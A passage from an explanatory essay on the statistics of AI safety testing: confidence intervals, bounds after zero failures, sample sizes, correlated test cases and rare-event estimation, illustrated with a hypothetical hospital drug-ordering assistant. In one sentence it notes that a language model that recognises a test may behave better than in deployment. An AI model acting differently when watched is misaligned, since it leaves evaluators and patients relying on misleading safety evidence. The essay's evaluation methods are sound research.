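The choice of interval method matters little for large tests with plenty of failures. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 300 positive cases among 2,000 texts, where the normal interval is 13.4% to 16.6% and Wilson's is 13.5% to 16.6%. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests, so there is no reason to switch back to the normal interval.

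For safety tests, a threshold of "a few hundred" cases is too lenient, because the number of failures is what matters. Brown and colleagues considered a true rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the normal interval's coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 cases and then drops to 79.2% at 592, where the interval for a single failure stops just short of 0.5%. Many textbooks instead require at least five expected failures and five expected successes, a rule that the hospital, with exactly five failures, would probably have thought it met. Brown and colleagues show that this rule also fails, because for a test of any size, some true rates satisfy it but have coverage of about 87.5% or less.

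### A guarantee or a narrower interval

Clopper–Pearson is the only one of the four intervals whose coverage is at least 95% for every true rate. Wilson's coverage averages about 95% but is lower for some true rates. Thulin found that with 250 cases and true rates between 1% and 99%, the worst coverage was about 93% for Wilson and about 88% for Jeffreys.

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless guaranteed coverage is required, and many evaluators agree. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, chose the Wilson interval because it is narrower and still behaves well near 0% and 100%. However, Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals, such as Clopper–Pearson, and that statisticians have traditionally considered overconfidence worse than underconfidence.

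Thulin also calculated that the guarantee makes the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than Wilson's by approximately 1/*n* on average, which is 0.8 percentage points for 120 cases. For the hospital's five failures, the actual difference is 0.5 points, most of it at the lower end. The effect on the number of cases needed can be more noticeable. If the true rate is 5% and the evaluators want an interval five points wide on average, they need 329 cases with Clopper–Pearson and about 40 fewer with the Jeffreys interval. With four wordings per scenario, the hospital would have to write about ten more scenarios to use Clopper–Pearson.

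The direction of the errors also matters. Brown and colleagues found that the Wilson interval's coverage drops to about 84% at certain very low true rates. In a test of 120 cases, this happens when the true rate is just below 0.15%, because a single failure gives an interval that starts at 0.15%. The interval then overstates the danger, which is a less serious mistake in a safety test than understating it. The normal interval tends to understate the danger because its upper limit is too low.

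For a results table, Wilson is a good default because it is easy to calculate and its upper limit here is within 0.1 points of Clopper–Pearson's. A claim that the failure rate is below some figure calls for Clopper–Pearson, because people will rely on that figure and guaranteeing the coverage barely changes the upper limit. The guarantee assumes that cases are independent and have the same chance of failure. Thulin defends exact methods partly because we can often be sure the binomial model is correct, but the hospital can't be sure of that when it tests four wordings of each scenario.

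### One-sided and two-sided bounds

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. A hospital deciding whether to use the assistant may care only whether the failure rate is too high, in which case it can put the whole 5% at the upper end and report a one-sided upper bound. The Clopper–Pearson version is B(0.95; *x* + 1, *n* − *x*), which is 8.6% for 5 failures in 120. The upper limit of the two-sided interval, 9.5%, is a one-sided upper bound at 97.5% confidence.

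The one-sided bound and the two-sided interval are both legitimate, but the evaluators should choose between them before they see the results. Suppose the hospital had decided to accept the assistant only if it could be confident that the failure rate was below 9%. The assistant would pass with the one-sided bound and fail with the two-sided interval.

The approximate methods are less reliable for one-sided bounds. In a two-sided interval, errors at the two ends can partly cancel out. For example, the true rate lies above the normal interval's upper limit too often, but below its lower limit too rarely. A one-sided bound has no second limit to offset its error. The normal method gives an upper bound of 7.2% for the hospital, but if the true rate were 7.2%, five or fewer failures would occur in 13% of tests, when the bound allows only 5%. Wilson's method gives a bound of 8.3%, and at that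 rate five or fewer failures would occur in 6% of tests. Thulin leaves the one-sided versions of both methods out of the comparison because of their "very poor performance".

The lower bound is useful for showing that a system is dangerous, because it indicates how often the system fails at a minimum. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson to the probability that a model produces harmful output, and finds that the lower bound is often zero. When harmful outputs are rare, it takes an enormous number of samples to get a higher bound. For the hospital, a single failure in 120 cases would put the one-sided 95% lower bound above zero, but only at 0.04%.

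### Subgroups, and counts beside percentages

Intervals widen quickly when evaluators divide a small test into groups. Suppose that six of the 30 scenarios (24 requests) involve patients with kidney disease, and that one of the scenarios that failed twice is among them. The failure rate is then 2/24 (8.3%) for these patients and 3/96 (3.1%) for everyone else, with Wilson intervals of 2.3% to 25.8% and 1.1% to 8.8%. The data are compatible with no difference between the groups, even though the first rate is almost three times the second.

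*Not the Same Protector* has 30 responses for each combination of model and condition. When a behaviour never appeared in a group of 30, the interval was 0% to 11.4%, and when it appeared in half of them, the interval was 33.2% to 66.8%. Reporting more groups raises the chance that at least one interval misses its true rate. With ten independent groups and 95% intervals, that chance is about 40%. Evaluators should therefore choose a few important subgroups in advance and treat any surprising result elsewhere as a reason for more testing.

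A percentage without its counts conceals all of this. These three tests have the same observed rate:

| Failures and cases | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 24 | 4.2% | 0.7% to 20.2% |
| 5 of 120 | 4.2% | 1.8% to 9.4% |
| 50 of 1,200 | 4.2% | 3.2% to 5.5% |

Readers need the counts, not just a percentage such as "4.2%", to calculate an interval using the method and confidence level they prefer, or to combine the result with another test.

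The interval also has to use the same counts as the rate. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) calculates unsafe-response rates over all responses and over only those in which the model answered, and the Wilson interval for the second kind of rate uses the number of answers as *n*. If the hospital reports its five failures as a share of the 36 harmful drafts, *n* is 36 and the interval is 6.1% to 28.7%.

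## What a test with no failures shows

None of the hospital's 120 hazardous requests led to a severe failure. That is the best possible result for a test of this size, but the true failure rate could still be far too high. Suppose the assistant receives ten hazardous requests a day and fails severely on 2.5% of them, or about one every four days. An assistant with that failure rate would still complete a 120-request test without a severe failure about once in 20 attempts.

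### The rule of three

If each hazardous request has an independent chance *p* of a severe failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 120 cases the bound is 2.5%. The formula is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound with zero failures. A two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the upper limit to 3.0%. The one-sided bound is a natural choice because the lower limit is zero either way. However, a results table that gives two-sided intervals for its other counts should use 3.0% here or label the difference.

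There is a shortcut. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications during a boom in keyhole surgery. They give the rule for more than 30 cases, since in smaller tests it overstates the bound:

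| Cases, with no failures | Rule of three | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Upper limit of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.60% | 0.74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose an older drug checker had two severe failures in 200 cases, a rate of 1.0%. It would look safer than the assistant, whose bound is 2.5%, even though the assistant had no severe failures. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people mix methods in this way because the rule of three has no equally simple version for tests with failures. It also warns that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If the hospital tested ten equally common kinds of hazard with 120 cases each and saw no severe failures, the average of the ten bounds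 would be 2.5%, while the bound from all 1,200 cases together would be 0.25%.

### Choosing the number of cases in advance

Solving the same equation for *n* gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), the number of cases a system must pass without a failure to support a target failure rate of *p*. To allow one failure, evaluators need the smallest *n* for which a system at the target rate would have zero or one failure in at most 5% of such tests.

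| To show that the true rate is below | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Allowing one failure requires about 60% more cases, but it makes a good system more likely to pass. If the target failure rate is 1% and the true rate is 0.1%, the system has a 74% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure and a 92% chance of getting through 473 cases with at most one.

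The evaluators have to choose between the two plans before they start. Suppose they plan for 299 cases with no failures, see one failure, and extend the test to 473 cases. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

To show that the rate of severe failures is below 1%, the hospital would need 179 more clean cases, or about 45 new scenarios, even if every wording counts as a separate case.

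### How often an unsafe system passes

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how often a system with a given harm rate would pass a test with no harmful outputs, and calls this the probability of false certification. In the table below, the first column of results applies the formula to the hospital's test, and the others come from Kaur. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest test suite Kaur examined has 2,100.

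| True failure rate | 120 cases | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Kaur then compared eight well-known suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%. None comes close to the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. The comparison covers only size, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and used only the number of prompts from each suite. The suites also measure different things. One consists of harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and another is a multiple-choice quiz about safety.

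Kaur's conclusion is more favourable to small tests than that of many critics. For common harms, a few hundred clean cases are strong evidence, and Kaur argues that a clean result can even be stronger evidence than a failure. To see how, take two hypotheses about the hospital's assistant, one with a severe failure rate twice the other. The odds below show how many times likelier each result is under the hypothesis it favours:

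| The two possible rates | No severe failures in 120 | One severe failure in 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 2.5% | 23 to 1 for 2.5% | 11 to 1 for 2.5% |
| 1% or 0.5% | 1.8 to 1 for 0.5% | 1.1 to 1 for 1% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.06 to 1 for 0.05% | 1.9 to 1 for 0.1% |

When both hypothesised failure rates are very low, a test with no failures is likely under either, so it hardly distinguishes between them. If one rate is double the other, a single failure is about twice as likely under the higher rate at these low rates. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.69/*n*, where *n* is the number of test cases. That is 0.58% for 120 cases and 0.13% for 520. Above that rate, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure.

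The claim is less surprising than it sounds, because both a clean test and a single failure favour the lower harm rate in Kaur's main example. That example compares rates of 1% and 0.5% with 520 prompts. The odds in favour of the lower rate are 14 to 1 after a clean test and 7 to 1 after a single failure, since a 1% rate would produce about five failures. A single failure favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 1.4/*n*, or 1.2% for the hospital.

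Even one reproducible failure, such as a dangerous order for a patient on warfarin, also proves that the system can produce that harm, which no number of test cases without a failure can rule out.

### When the bound stops applying

The calculation treats the cases as independent. If the four wordings of each scenario always succeed or fail together, the hospital effectively has 30 cases and the bound is 9.5%. The correct bound is probably between 2.5% and 9.5%. Kaur notes that similarity between cases always raises the chance of a result with no failures, so ignoring it makes a system look safer than the test supports.

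Unequal difficulty is less of a problem because the bound on the average rate still holds. If half the cases had no chance of a severe failure and the other half had a 5% chance, the average would be 2.5%. The chance of a clean test would then be 4.6%, compared with 4.8% if every case had a 2.5% chance of a severe failure.

A more serious problem is that the requests in use may differ from those in the test. As Kaur points out, a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the two sets of requests are alike. All the severe failures could involve a kind of request that the test left out. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This shows only that the benchmarks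 differ from ordinary chat, which their designers never meant them to resemble. Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

The system can change too. A language model that recognises a test may behave better than it does on the wards. The hospital will also want to fix the five moderate and minor failures it found, and the 120 clean cases describe the system before those fixes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount. In their view, the only way to become confident that a fix introduced no new fault is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by one. Changing the reviewer model's prompt could easily introduce new faults, so the hospital should count only the clean cases run since the last change.

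### Very low failure rates

Engineers in some industries want failure rates far below any in the tables above. Gaulin's *National Academies Report Calls for Stronger Machine Learning Safety Standards* quotes George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who says that people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, but safety-critical systems need error rates around one in a billion. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

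Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing for such a rate would take. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the common bugs show up early and the remaining ones become rarer.

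Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run ten a second, they can check the same requirement in about 16 months. The hospital's assistant is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because it handles separate requests and can draft thousands of test orders overnight, but the need to judge those orders limits the size of the test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, two decades after their first paper, that faster computers have made very large tests feasible, and that the doubt is now whether the test equipment and the method of judging outputs can be trusted.

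Their earlier paper also shows how little a clean record proves. With a uniform prior, a period without failures leaves only a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. For separate test cases, the chance that the next *m* are clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 120 cases without a severe failure, the hospital has a 50.2% chance of getting through the next 120 hazardous requests (12 days at ten a day) without one, and a 9% chance of getting through the next 1,200.

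The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

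That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths occur. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing that they were safer.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) replied on a mailing list for safety engineers that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are much more common, so about a million miles would be enough. Seat belts and airbags would still prevent deaths in most crashes. Thomas (2016) added in the same discussion that the cars would have to face the same conditions as human drivers, and just as often.

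The hospital could apply Bishop's idea to its three moderate failures. If one in 20 errors of at least moderate severity were severe, the severe failure rate would be roughly 0.1%. This assumes that the assistant's errors are severe as often as the errors the hospital took the ratio from. A language model might make fewer small errors than a tired doctor but more bizarre ones, which would make the ratio misleading.

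The limit on what testing can prove depends on how many cases the evaluators can run and how confident they need to be. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, which they had never proposed. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who initially considers a dangerous and an acceptable system equally likely, and who thinks releasing a dangerous one is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the dangerous system has a harm rate of 1% and the acceptable one 0.5%, this regulator needs 915 clean cases before approving release. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the regulator needs 92,097.

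### Using prior evidence

The 50% result assumes complete prior ignorance, which Littlewood and Strigini themselves call rather unrealistic. A hospital may know that the rule checker has worked well for years, or that the vendor's earlier products were safe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include such knowledge in the calculation, particularly when there are no failures. It also points out that different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. For the hospital's 120 clean cases, two supposedly neutral priors give different 95% upper bounds, 2.4% for the uniform prior and 1.6% for the Jeffreys prior.

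However, the conclusion can depend mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In their example, the observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test began, so the test added only four percentage points.

A vendor's good record on earlier products is also weaker evidence than it seems. If its last five products all met the requirement, and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that the next one will too is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. Even that estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and a vendor's first product built on a language model could be very different from its earlier ones.

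One response is to use the prior evidence but interpret it pessimistically. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that safety arguments will continue to rely on expert judgment and look for conservative ways to use it. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the assistant's severe failure rate is at most 0.1% and says nothing about the remaining 10%. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that the assistant fails severely on every hazardous request, so the overall chance of a severe failure on the next one could be as high as 10.1%.

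The 120 clean cases rule out a system that always fails. The most damaging possibility left is a system that fails about 1% of the time, which could plausibly have passed the test. With that as the worst case, the chance of a severe failure on the next request is at most 0.13%, compared with 0.8% under a uniform prior.

The method does not make the hospital more than 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.1%. The test couldn't distinguish a true rate of exactly 0.1% from one very slightly above it. The result also depends on the expert's 90% confidence being justified, which the test does not check.

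*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to deliberate pessimism because it can backfire when people use the result in a later decision. For instance, exaggerating the assistant's risk could lead the hospital to keep a worse system. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than conservative and using the whole range of plausible rates. This seems right for the hospital's choice between systems. But for a public claim that severe failures are below some rate, a pessimistic estimate is easier to defend to someone who doesn't share the expert's optimism.

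### Harder test cases

If severe failures happen only in unusual situations, evaluators can save effort by testing those situations. Suppose that 2% of hazardous requests involve three or more interacting drugs, and that severe failures happen only in those requests. If a test of 120 such requests finds no severe failures, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 2.5% for that group, or 0.05% for all hazardous requests. A test drawn from all hazardous requests would need about 6,000 cases to give the same bound. To use this method, the hospital would have to know how common the group is and be right that severe failures happen only within it.

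That second condition is hard to meet with software. An engineer can overload a bridge and infer that it will hold a normal load, because strain increases with weight. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no comparable scale of difficulty. Specific, non-obvious combinations of events cause its failures, so passing the cases that look hardest to humans doesn't guarantee passing those that look easier.

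Evaluators can also search for failures instead of using a fixed list of cases. Kaur shows that an unsuccessful search can be strong evidence that a system is acceptable, but its strength depends on how often the same search would succeed on an acceptable system as well as on a dangerous one. If the search would succeed on 90% of attempts against a dangerous system and 10% against an acceptable one, a single unsuccessful search favours the system being acceptable by 9 to 1. If the figures were 90% and 85%, even five unsuccessful searches would favour it by less than 8 to 1.

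The hospital could learn the first figure by building a deliberately faulty assistant, perhaps one without access to kidney function data, and recording how often testers find a severe failure in it. Kaur calls this a positive control and notes that almost nobody reports the result. The result is informative only if the real assistant's faults are about as easy to find as the planted one. The second figure is harder to get because it requires a system that everybody agrees is acceptable.

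A search also counts as one trial, even if an expert tries 100 requests, choosing each one based on the last answer. It is of little use for estimating a failure rate because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it, finding a failure "is not the same as estimating its probability".

### Extrapolating from near-failures

A pass-or-fail result discards information about how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to recover that information. For each request, they measure how often the model would produce the harmful output if asked repeatedly. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests in the test to the riskier ones that will turn up in use.

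The extrapolation relies on a pattern from the statistics of extreme values. The researchers convert each request's chance of a severe failure, *p*, to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The highest scores tend to lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Suppose one request in 10 has at least a 0.1% chance of a severe failure, and one in 100 has at least a 1% chance. On that line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln *p* by the same number, here two-thirds. One request in 1,000 would then have at least a 4.6% chance, and one in 10,000 at least a 13% chance. Even with this pattern present, a test of one draft per request on 120 requests could easily find no severe failures.

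Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances, and used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, including forecasts from only 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The largest deployments they simulated were 1,000 times the size of the test. They drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, so they didn't check what happens when users change their behaviour.

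Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast assumes that the scores stay on the line far beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of request that will turn out to be riskiest. Neither assumption is safe. When they tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest chance of a response starting with an offensive word for all eleven models. They propose training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. A hospital that buys a finished model could not do this training itself.

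The method also requires the chance of harm for each request, which takes many samples to measure when it is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model chose the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

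To reduce the sampling needed, evaluators can alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-hundredth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It works only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Evaluators also need access to the model's internals, which rules out many commercial models.

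*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare bad behaviour using only the model's answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps the share that produced the worst behaviour, creates variations of those prompts that produce behaviour at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. As few as 200 answers were enough for an estimate.

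The researchers tested this on excessively long and repetitive answers, which a program can score on a continuous scale. The hospital would need a similar scale for how close an order came to causing severe harm, and a way to generate realistic clinical requests at random. The study's prompts were strings of words chosen by a mathematical procedure, and the researchers say their results are not estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

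## Test cases that are not independent or not fresh

Most of the calculations so far have treated the hospital's 120 hazardous requests as unrelated, but the five failures suggest that they aren't. All five came from three of the 30 scenarios, two of which failed in two wordings each. If failures occurred at random among the requests, five failures would involve three or fewer scenarios only 1.3% of the time.

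If the assistant hasn't learned that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, it will probably make the same mistake however the doctor phrases the request. Testing a second wording therefore provides less new information than testing a second scenario would.

### The design effect

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the cases were independent. For groups of *m* cases each, it is approximately

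1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 if the outcomes for different wordings of a scenario are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect.

The hospital can estimate *ρ* by comparing pairs of wordings. Each scenario has six pairs, for 180 in all, and both wordings failed in two of them (1.11%). If the wordings failed independently, the expected share would be 4.17% squared, or 0.17%. Dividing the difference by *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) gives a *ρ* of about 0.23.

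| *ρ* | Design effect | Effective cases | 95% upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 0.23 (estimated from the five failures) | 1.7 | 70 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 48 | 6.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 9.5% |

Three failing scenarios are too few to estimate *ρ* well, and it cannot be estimated for severe failures because there were none. The cautious choice is 9.5%, which holds however closely the wordings are related, as long as the scenarios are independent.

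Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, each underlying rule produced about 45 questions. The correlation within each rule's questions averaged 0.896 across 30 models, making the benchmark equivalent to 127 to 133 independent questions. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if all the questions were treated as independent. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per group and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

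Kaur also warns that putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula is only approximate, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate, is more principled. For *ρ* = 0.5, it gives the hospital a bound of 4.7% instead of 6.1%. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the nominal 120 cases alongside one from such a model.

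More wordings of a scenario soon add little to the effective sample size. When *ρ* is 0.5, four wordings count as 1.6 independent cases, and no number of wordings can count as more than two. The 30 scenarios could therefore never count as more than 60 cases. Extra wordings can still reveal a failure that the first one missed.

### Intervals for grouped cases

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for grouped questions. For each scenario, the evaluators add up the differences between its four results and the overall average. They then square these totals, add them together, take the square root and divide by the number of cases. Differences in the same direction within a scenario add up before squaring, which makes the standard error larger. For the hospital, it rises from 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

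Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups of related questions next to the number of questions.

The correction still relies on the normal approximation, so it has the same faults. The hospital's interval becomes −0.5% to 8.8%, and a test with no failures still gets an interval of zero width.

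Clustered intervals are also unreliable when there are few groups, because the method has to estimate the variation between groups from the groups themselves. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 2, 6, 20 and 60 groups of five questions. On the smaller tests, the intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have. The hospital has 30 groups, but 27 of them had no failures, so the estimate of that variation depends mostly on the other three.

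Bowyer and colleagues got the right coverage at every size with a hierarchical Bayesian model. In this model, each group has its own rate, scattered around an overall rate, and both the overall rate and the amount of scatter are estimated from the data. As in their simpler simulations, the data matched the model's assumptions, but even with mismatched priors, its coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal approximation.

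With their priors, the hospital's 120 requests without a severe failure give a 95% upper bound of about 6%. That figure depends heavily on the prior for the scatter, which implies a typical *ρ* of about 0.6. A test without failures provides little evidence about whether 0.6 is right.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, extends the approach to several levels, such as attempts within questions and questions within subject areas. Its models use "partial pooling", which pulls the estimate for a group with little data towards the average of the others. Luettgau and colleagues say this keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points. Evaluators have to do extra work to choose priors and check that the model fits, so a hospital without a statistician could reasonably report the 9.5% bound instead.

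All of this concerns the failure rate of one configuration. *Who Gets Named* points out that when several configurations answer the same requests, the shared cases make the comparison between them more precise, so widening its interval by the design effect would be a mistake.

### Running the same case again

Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so evaluators often run each case more than once. Like the four wordings, the repeated answers form a group and can be very highly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings gave as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model. Even for the model whose ratings were least correlated, no number of repeated ratings would have given more information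 than two independent ones.

Reports sometimes mix counts of prompts with counts of responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, according to which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt from the card, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not a rate per response, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

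*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compares running each prompt a few times with running it many times. The study gave four language models about 225 prompts, five from each category of a safety benchmark. Broadwater first ran each prompt three times at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. On average, 14.4% of responses were failures, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures.

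Broadwater then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Some prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, even at temperature zero. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 runs. Models with similar scores on the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. In a separate trial of one model, with 100 runs per prompt, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0.

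Broadwater's conclusion that short tests systematically underestimate the risk holds for the number of prompts that can fail, but not for the average failure rate. A prompt that fails one time in ten will usually pass three times in a row, so a short test will usually miss it. Three runs per prompt give a noisier estimate of the average failure rate than 100 runs, but not a systematically lower one.

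Broadwater also treats every run as an independent trial. That is reasonable for repeated runs of one prompt, but not for a total across prompts, because several prompts failed every time in the short test while most never did. If responses to the same prompt were as closely correlated as in *Who Gets Named*, 22,500 responses to 225 prompts would give about as much information as 850 independent ones.

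Repeated runs would help the hospital find intermittent failures and show whether failures always come from the same requests. Consistency matters because developers can target failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that shift unpredictably between tasks, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which describes tests of 14 models with five runs per task.

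More runs also reduce the noise in an estimate, up to a point. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead, unless the evaluators want to study the model at that temperature. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

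Averaging over repeated runs often helps more when comparing two models. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the noise from repeated runs was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs therefore made real differences much easier to detect.

But repeated runs can't replace new scenarios. If the hospital ran its 120 hazardous requests ten times each without a severe failure, treating the 1,200 drafts as independent would give an upper bound of 0.25% on the severe failure rate. If each request always leads to the same outcome, the extra runs add no information and the bound is still 2.5%, or 9.5% if all four wordings of a scenario also lead to the same outcome.

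### Reusing the test

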